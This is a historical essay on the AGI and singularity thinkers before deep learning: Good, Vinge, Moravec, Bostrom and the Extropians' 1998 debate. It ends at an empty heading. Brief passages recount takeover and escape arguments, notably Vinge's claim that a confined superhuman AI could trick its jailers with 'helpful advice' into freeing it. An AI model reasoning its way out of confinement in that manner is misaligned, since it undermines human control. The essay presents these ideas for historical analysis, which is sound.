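# The artificial general intelligence community before deep learning: its members, its arguments and its influence

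## Background: who still discussed human-level AI, and why so few

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Narrow AI means a system for one kind of task, such as playing chess or scoring credit applications. For about two decades before 2012, nearly all working AI was narrow, and few AI researchers said in public that they hoped to build anything else. Those who did came mostly from three small groups: science fiction readers and writers, transhumanists (who hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits), and some researchers working on general learning algorithms. Between the 1960s and 2014, they worked out many of the arguments about superhuman machines that AI laboratories and governments later took up.

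### How the field gave up its first aim

The founders of AI had openly aimed for human-level AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy et al. (1955) proposed that ten men study the subject for two months the following summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and "improve themselves". They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

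Herbert Simon, another founder, made a bolder forecast in 1960, writing that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Haigh attributes part of the later disappointment to researchers' discovery that most of the main problems in planning, game playing and learning were NP-complete or worse, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Techniques that worked on toy problems ran out of time and memory on large ones.

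Disappointment mattered a great deal because AI had few sponsors and little to sell. In 1966 ALPAC, a panel set up by American government agencies, judged machine translation harshly, and American funding for it dried up. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill divided the field into practical automation (category A), computer studies of the brain (category C) and a "bridge" (category B) meant to join the two into a single science. He found a widespread feeling that progress on the bridge had been even more disappointing than on the rest. He criticized the field's general ambition but was willing to see the narrow applications continue. According to Haigh, the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the same year the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon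 research agency and AI's largest sponsor, from funding work without direct military relevance.

Popular histories call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence in the field fell. Haigh thinks it never happened. The main American association of AI specialists had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, and people from those laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Membership is a poor measure of grant funding, but its growth is evidence against a general collapse.

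The next AI winter is undisputed. In the early 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of hand-written rules taken from interviews with specialists. A leading example was XCON, which worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. At a 1984 conference the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the flagship projects failed, funding vanished and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this came true within a few years, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Companies had to hire new experts to maintain software that was meant to replace experts, and by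 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its rules. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

AI had already become narrow before this collapse, as expert systems themselves show. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) describes how researchers who had set out to write general problem solvers turned to "performance programs", which were highly competent within one speciality. They did so for technical reasons, because general reasoning engines needed enormous background knowledge and restricting the subject made the problem tractable. The winter added a penalty for large claims. By 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks could write that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more", a remark that Haigh quotes in *Between the Booms*,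 published in Communications of the ACM.

### The cost to a career

Ben Goertzel, who later organised the first conferences on AGI, began working on the subject at 16 and took a doctorate in mathematics partly to avoid the narrow AI then popular in computer science departments. Until about 2002 he thought it hopeless to look for a wider community. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist, held a small, free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, largely at Klein's expense. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that at the workshop he realised many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" and even running research projects they did not discuss because of the risk to their reputations.

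Goertzel was promoting a movement, and the people who came to a free AGI workshop were not a representative sample of the profession, but others noticed the same caution. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website, quotes the Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson complaining that colleagues feared for their newly won "respectability" and so preferred programs that assist human thought to programs that might equal it. Bostrom adds that Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston felt much the same. These were some of the most senior people in AI, so they could complain with little risk.

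Younger people had more to lose, unless they had an institution of their own. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Goertzel was editing, later helped found a laboratory, DeepMind, where he could raise the subject openly. TIME reported in 2023 that he would often talk to job applicants there about how soon AGI might arrive. Wealthy people had similar freedom. When Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, announced a company in 2005 that would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI, newspapers across the United States ran the story. Kassan, writing in *Skeptic* magazine, attributed the coverage to Hawkins's standing as a wealthy and respected inventor, and argued that human-level AI was still far off.

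Outsiders who spoke freely about human-level AI lost credibility. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two of the best known, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls this judgement reasonable for its time, since neither formal theory nor observation yet supported such grand claims.

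### Deep learning and the choice of 2012

The method that changed this came from people who mostly avoided the word "AI". A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Instead, a training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, changes every weight slightly, and repeats this over many examples. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers and large data sets. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the backward step widely known in 1986, but for years computers were too slow and data too scarce for most uses. Mainstream AI researchers had meanwhile defined their field around hand-coded symbols, so neural-network researchers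 called their work machine learning or pattern recognition and held their own conferences. Haigh notes that as late as 2011, the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee and few accepted.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, which tested how well programs recognised the contents of photographs. Running on cheap graphics processors, AlexNet easily beat programs that used specialised algorithms refined over years, and a burst of investment followed. Ending this history in 2012 is a convention, since neural networks were reading bank cheques in 1996 and Hinton's group had matched Microsoft's speech recognition in 2009. But it is a reasonable place to stop, because from then on a single family of methods kept producing the best results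 on unrelated tasks, and people could begin to compare arguments about future machines with how existing ones behaved.

The community's common reading, here called the canon, ends two years later with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Burden et al. treat the book as the culmination of an era of largely theoretical work, after which more researchers turned to experiments. The book gathered most of the earlier writers' arguments and brought them to a far larger audience.

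### Three groups that overlapped

The table lists twelve people whose work recurs in this history. The group labels are approximate, and I. J. Good wrote before much of a community existed.

| Person | Training | Group or groups | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Mathematics | Researcher | Argued in 1965 that machines designing better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion" |
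| Ray Solomonoff | Physics | Researcher | Devised a general mathematical theory of prediction |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematics | Science fiction; also a professor of computer science | Popularised the "singularity", the point past which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable |
| Ray Kurzweil | Computer science and literature | Transhumanist | Forecast the singularity for 2045 in popular books |
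| Max More | Philosophy | Transhumanist | Co-founded the Extropians, a mostly libertarian transhumanist group with an influential mailing list |
| Robin Hanson | Physics, philosophy of science, social science | Transhumanist; former AI researcher | Analysed the economics of machines that replace human workers |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Transhumanist | Defined superintelligence and set out its dangers systematically |
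| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught | Science fiction; transhumanist | Proposed "Friendly AI", a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity |
| Steve Omohundro | Physics | Researcher | Argued that AI systems with very different goals would all seek survival and resources |
| Ben Goertzel | Mathematics | Researcher; transhumanist | Organised AGI as a research field |
| Marcus Hutter | Physics and computer science | Researcher | Defined AIXI, an ideal learning agent that no real computer can run |
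| Shane Legg | Mathematics and computer science | Researcher | Suggested the name AGI; co-founded DeepMind |

Only Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine intelligence. The others came from physics, mathematics or philosophy, or had no doctorate. Their backgrounds help explain why they spoke up, since AI departments had little influence over their careers. Their backgrounds also gave specialists an easy reason to ignore them.

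The word "outsider" can mislead, because several of these people had worked in computing. Vinge taught computer science at San Diego State University while writing the novels that made him known. Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. Goertzel ran software companies, served as vice chairman of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and also wrote experimental fiction. Klein was chiefly interested in human immortality, and came to AI because Goertzel persuaded him that AGI would be a good way to solve the biology of ageing. Academics also contributed to science fiction, as when Minsky advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* on its murderous computer, HAL.

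### People the three groups leave out

Several academics never gave up the field's original aim of human-level AI. Nilsson argued in 1995 that AI was about to return to pursuing general, humanlike competence, with narrow programs serving as its tools. In 2008 he was still lecturing Stanford students on the subject (*Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*). In his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he wrote that human-level AI would probably arrive within this century, and he discussed Omohundro's warnings and Hanson's economics.

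Douglas Lenat left Stanford in the 1980s to build Cyc, a store of hand-written common-sense knowledge that he hoped would let a program read an encyclopaedia and go on learning by itself. He first thought it would need a couple of million general statements. By the time Nilsson wrote, Cyc had more than five million and Lenat had raised his estimate to about 200 million.

At Carnegie Mellon, the roboticist Hans Moravec blamed a lack of computing power. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second for decades, which Moravec thought was less than an insect's behaviour requires, and then grew a thousandfold between 1990 and 2000. AlexNet's dependence on graphics processors gives his explanation some support.

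SOAR was a long-running attempt to find one program structure that could support every kind of thinking. Paul Rosenbloom, one of its leading researchers, regularly attended Goertzel's conferences. But Goertzel chose not to build his movement on the older academic discussions, because he thought they tied the goal of human-level AI too closely to particular methods.

Some neural-network researchers also privately hoped for general intelligence. It is hard to say how many, because people who hide an ambition leave few documents. Mailing lists and blogs survive, so a history that relies on them may make the people who wrote them look more central than they were. Participants also wrote many of the histories. Nilsson called himself an "insider". When Muehlhauser interviewed Goertzel, he was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that grew up around Yudkowsky's work,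 and Goertzel was one of its advisers. Burden et al. write from within the field of AI safety and build their account of the 2000s mainly around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They also date the institute's change of name to 2012, a year early. Haigh, a professional historian, has less at stake, but he warns that English-language accounts treat AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during the American AI winter.

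## First arguments for superhuman machines, 1951 to 1999

### Turing's talk and Williamson's story

The suggestion that machines might one day take charge is older than AI as a field. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in 1951, four years before the Dartmouth proposal, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. Most of the talk concerns how to make a machine that learns. Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and having a schoolmaster train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The schoolmaster would know nothing detailed about the machine's inner workings.

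Turing discussed the consequences only in the last paragraph. He thought that once such machines existed, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would overtake them. Turing did not explain why cleverer machines would want control or how people would lose it.

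The American writer Jack Williamson had already imagined one way of losing control of machines in his story *With Folded Hands* (1947), about robots commanded to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X — “With Folded Hands” by Jack Williamson*, the robots do every job faultlessly, but they take the command so seriously that they remove human choice wherever they judge it harmful. They lobotomise people who resist. They never rebel. The disaster comes from the difference between the words of the command and what a sensible person would have meant by them, which later writers on AI risk put at the centre of their arguments.

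### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect machines to far surpass people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

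Good described a path to this point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby and, for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

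Good also saw some difficulties. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries do when they grow too big. Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such limit, though he had little evidence either way.

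The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper usually dated 1965. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
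4. Those machines would design better ones still, and the gains would stay large from one generation to the next.
5. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good thought it more probable than not that they would do so in the twentieth century.)
6. Therefore an "intelligence explosion" will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

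Premise 3 follows from the first two, but premise 4 does not follow from any of the others. Good never stated it separately and wrote only that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). One round of improvement is easy to defend. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, then it can design something better than itself. Defending further rounds requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

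That could be false in several ways. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be much better designers, or returns may diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be better than the last, but even an endless series of such gains would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total, so there would be no explosion.

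Chalmers thought a weaker premise would be enough. The thesis need only hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. But whether such a system exists is an empirical question, and in 1965 nobody had relevant data. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) still considers the growth assumptions scientifically implausible. Since 2008, other writers have tried to settle the question with equations for self-improvement.

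### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of superhuman machines through writing fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and those who follow the trends honestly soon have to write about minds far above their own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge recalled that more and more of these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations showed it arriving soon.

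Vinge's own fiction tries several ways around the difficulty of writing about superhuman minds. *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world, includes an artificial mind of roughly human ability that runs too slowly to hold a conversation in real time. Vinge could describe this mind because it was not superhuman. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped millions of years find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. Some of them suspect a singularity, but Vinge never has to show it. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of physics so that superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy. The characters further in can therefore be ones that readers understand.

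Stewart Brand wrote that people often mentioned Vinge's *True Names* as an inspiration to the pioneers of online computing, in his introduction to *Technological Singularity* (1993), a magazine version of Vinge's paper. Vinge first argued for the singularity outside fiction in a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling" at the subject. Ten years later he made the full case at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

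The word itself was older. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that John von Neumann, another founder of computing, had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress going ever faster. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the matter, and he listed four ways in which it might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
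- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, because most of these routes depended on better hardware, and hardware had improved very steadily. He thought amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He therefore recommended research on brain interfaces, tools for group work, and chess teams that combined people with programs.

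Vinge was less hopeful than Good about control. He argued against confining a superhuman machine and merely consulting it, comparing the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, such a person could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally free the prisoner. He argued that building rules into the machine would not work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted rivals. For the same reason, he thought a country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

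The argument from competition has some support in economic and military history. The prison story assumes more: a captive that wants to leave and jailers who act on advice they cannot check. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for the period after the singularity. He said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Members of the Extropians' mailing list debated the paper with him in September 1998, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues' *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* preserves the exchange.

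### Measuring the brain in instructions per second

The dates depended on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Vinge relied on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the best-known version of the calculation. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood what it does and researchers in his own field had written programs to do something similar.

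The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports whether an edge or a movement is present in one small patch of the image, and the whole picture is refreshed about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. So matching the retina takes:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

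Computer engineers would call this 1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain is about as hard to imitate, volume for volume, then:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second

Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 could already run at a few million MIPS, but he expected nobody to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when so many people were available for less money. The important date was therefore when enough computing power to imitate a person would cost about $1,000. AI and robotics programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, so they needed 200,000 times more, or 100 million MIPS. That increase requires between 17 and 18 doublings, which would take about 26 years at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months, giving a date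 of 2024. Moravec thought the pace had since quickened but might vary, and he gave the 2020s as his estimate.

The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the scaling by volume. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. If he had scaled by neuron count instead, his figure for the brain would have been a hundred times smaller. He checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

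Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower bound in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). For an upper bound, he assumed a computer would have to imitate every neuron separately. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which comes to about 10¹⁷ operations a second after rounding. Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection.

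| Forecaster | Method | Operations a second | Kind of computer | Date expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | About $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, lower bound | Moravec's estimate | 10¹⁴ | Best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | Every neuron separately | 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil | Every connection separately | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About $1,000 | About 2020 |

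The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but the dates differ by only a couple of decades, because when computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error shifts the date by ten years. This made the forecasts look more robust than the knowledge of the brain behind them, and it held only if the doubling continued. Bostrom trusted the trend for only about another fifteen years.

### The missing software

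The forecasters knew the objection that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. Vinge expected the search for that program to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and concluded that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

Moravec answered that slow hardware had held software back. He argued that people began to write a different kind of program once AI programs had more than the 1 MIPS of earlier decades. Around 1990, programs that read printed text ran on 10-MIPS computers and used detectors that programmers had built by hand to recognize parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Moravec expected robots to develop similarly. Large computers at the factory would process large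 training sets under human supervision, and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines.

Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the program. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Such findings suggested to him that most of the cortex begins as a flexible, general-purpose learner, and that perhaps only two or three rules govern most of its learning. If so, engineers would need to discover only those rules and a modest amount of inborn structure, and the machine could learn the rest from experience. He estimated that this would take fifteen years, until 2012, but called that "a wild guess".

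Bostrom did not expect much from backpropagation, the training method that deep learning depends on, which works backwards through a network's layers. He wrote that it was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose too steeply as networks grew.

The objection still seemed strong in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that extrapolating hardware was therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would be surprised to see it before about 2040 but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

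### The forecasts in late 2026

Fast hardware alone did not produce intelligence. In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, within the period Bostrom had forecast. Bostrom added a postscript that year saying that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, and explained that he had meant only to set out the case for an early date.

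In 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Bostrom had guessed that the necessary neuroscience would arrive that year, but AlexNet owed little to recent discoveries about the brain. Its makers trained it with backpropagation, which researchers have since used on networks many thousands of times larger. Chalmers was right that a powerful computer is not enough, but backpropagation, one of the algorithms he thought nobody had found, was already more than twenty years old. It had lacked data and, as Moravec would have expected, computing power.

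His price forecast has also held up. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found hardware prices in line with it. Moravec himself had lost some confidence by then, and in 2009 he allowed another 20 to 30 years. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600 and does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is loose, because the card reaches this speed only on work that divides into many parallel calculations. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is about 250 times higher, so by his own figures cheap computers did not match the brain by the predicted date.

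Moravec was wrong about who would pay. AI companies train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, far more than the supercomputers he thought too valuable for the purpose. As he had already pointed out, this could make sense because a company needs to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for.

Good's guess that superhuman machines would arrive in 1978 was badly wrong, and so was his expectation that they would arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge's range has four full years left after 2026. The best AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at some things that most people find easy, so they are not superhuman across the board. Hardware did not level off in the way Vinge said would count against his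 prediction. But he misjudged the route to superhuman machines, since AI has advanced much further than the close union of people and computers that he thought would be easier.

None of this confirms premise 4 of Good's argument, that machines can go on to improve one another with large gains at every step. The hardware forecasts were about how soon machines might reach human ability, and people did nearly all the research that has brought machines this far. A forecast of that date could be correct even if no intelligence explosion followed.

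## The Extropians, 1988 to 2000

### A magazine and a mailing list

In 1988 Max O'Connor and Tom Bell, two graduate students in Los Angeles, produced 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. O'Connor, a British philosopher, soon renamed himself Max More. Bell, who later became a law professor, wrote as Tom Morrow. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and used it to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Readers who shared their hopes called themselves Extropians.

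The magazine had published 17 issues by 1996, according to Reboil's wiki page *Extropy*. In the second, O'Connor reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children*, a book about robots as humanity's descendants. The most frequent contributors included J. Storrs Hall, who worked on nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital money and contracts. Ralph Merkle, who wrote two articles, belonged to several of these circles. He had helped to invent public-key cryptography, did research on nanotechnology and supported cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later doctors can revive them. In *A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom quotes an earlier form of this hope, Benjamin Franklin's wish for a way to embalm drowned people so that somebody could later revive them.

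More and his colleagues started the mailing list in 1991 and held their first conference in 1994. Ben Goertzel, in his essay *The Extropian Creed*, counted Moravec, Minsky, Kurzweil and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler among the well-known names behind the movement. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote to the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors in the list's first archive, which covers roughly eight years. The messages include a racist email from Bostrom in 1996 that caused a scandal when it resurfaced in 2023.

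AI was a minority interest on the list. The *Extropians* subject index for August 2000 covers 1,633 messages, on topics including stem cells, genetically modified rice, gun laws, copyright, the safety of tofu and a camp at the Burning Man festival. Only a handful of subject lines mention AI or the singularity. One thread is titled "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", Hanson's slogan for a system of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies.

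### What Extropians were supposed to believe

More wrote the group's principles and revised them in public. The July 1996 version of *The Extropian Principles* had five, the last of which was "Spontaneous Order", meaning decentralised and voluntary cooperation. In early September 1998, More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, asked the list to criticise a draft with seven. The final seven were:

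- **Perpetual progress:** seek more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and an end to political, cultural and biological limits.
- **Self-transformation:** improve oneself morally, mentally and physically, including by changing the body and brain.
- **Practical optimism:** act on positive expectations.
- **Intelligent technology:** use science and technology to overcome natural limits.
- **Open society:** support free speech and experiment, and oppose authoritarian control.
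- **Self-direction:** think independently and take responsibility for oneself.
- **Rational thinking:** prefer reason and questioning to dogma.

"Open society" was a late replacement for "Spontaneous Order", a phrase associated with the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. More told the list about the change in October. The new phrase came from the philosopher Karl Popper and committed members to fewer economic views.

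*The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper The Observer, introduced the Extropians as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. The group's own reading list, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for doing without government, as well as Eric Drexler on nanotechnology and Richard Dawkins on genes. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later became Humanity+, for transhumanists of every political persuasion.

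### The September 1998 debate

Vinge's singularity was awkward for people committed to both rational thinking and perpetual progress. If nobody could know anything about the world after it, they could not reason about that world. When the list member Alexander Chislenko announced the debate's publication, he passed on a description of the idea as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson 1998), he announced a more structured discussion, in which people would write comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's own claims, Vinge would reply, and the list would then argue openly for two weeks. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names all 34 people he approached, including himself. Thirteen wrote comments, mostly list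 members and science fiction writers, since I. J. Good, Moravec, Minsky, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson did not contribute. Hanson also selected the 15 posts that are now the easiest introduction to the list discussion, although he was one of the main participants in the argument.

Much of the argument concerned speed. Yudkowsky, who turned 19 during the debate, had published a calculation in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that computers as capable as people take over the design of computers, and need two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

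2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite.

Hanson replied that this works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and people usually find the easy improvements first. For decades, computers had made chip designers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the design work had also become harder. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, faster thinking only cancels out the extra work, and every doubling still takes two years.

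Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. His own, bolder forecast was that with as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

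Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about where progress in AI comes from. Yudkowsky saw a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures", and expected a self-improving AI to advance in similar jumps. Hanson (1998) objected in *Singularity* that half a dozen big insights would fit on one page, and that anyone who understood the page would then be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, and concluded that most of the knowledge lay in many small insights. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with new research challenging the view that evolution proceeds by many tiny mutations. Deep learning has since partly supported both views. Its basic procedure fits on a page, but engineers needed years of small improvements to make it work on today's scale.

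More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would soon make itself superintelligent, or that a superintelligence would rapidly change the world. Cognitive scientists already had human-level minds and had not managed to make themselves superintelligent, so he saw no reason for an AI to do it quickly. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see much effect on productivity. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

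Hal Finney, a cryptographer, was more sympathetic to Vinge's view of how fast progress could be. He argued that the total power of computers might become thousands and then millions of times greater than that of all human brains, and that if computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, progress could accelerate greatly. Hanson replied that, at current rates of growth, this meant a doubling perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for what Vinge described.

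Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Finney sided with the critics of this view and compared people to butterflies instead. A butterfly knows nothing of human thought, but it flees from large animals and so predicts the one thing about people that matters to it. Finney and colleagues thought people might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans. Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison altogether. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can and already have several sciences of mind.

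Vinge conceded some points and narrowed his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and the second was that it would bring a kind of progress harder to understand than any before. He had also come to find a milder outcome more credible, in which the decision-making part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person but has extraordinarily good intuition. He still thought a very sudden change was most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large software.

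Hanson gave up at this point. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing. The complaint about the definition was fair, but Vinge had also made a prediction that people could later check. He would bet on stagnation if programmers kept writing large systems as predictable, hand-engineered software. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming. In that case, he said, people might best describe the most powerful systems in biological terms within ten or fifteen years, and fourteen years later a neural network won the ImageNet competition.

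### Hanson's economy of copied workers

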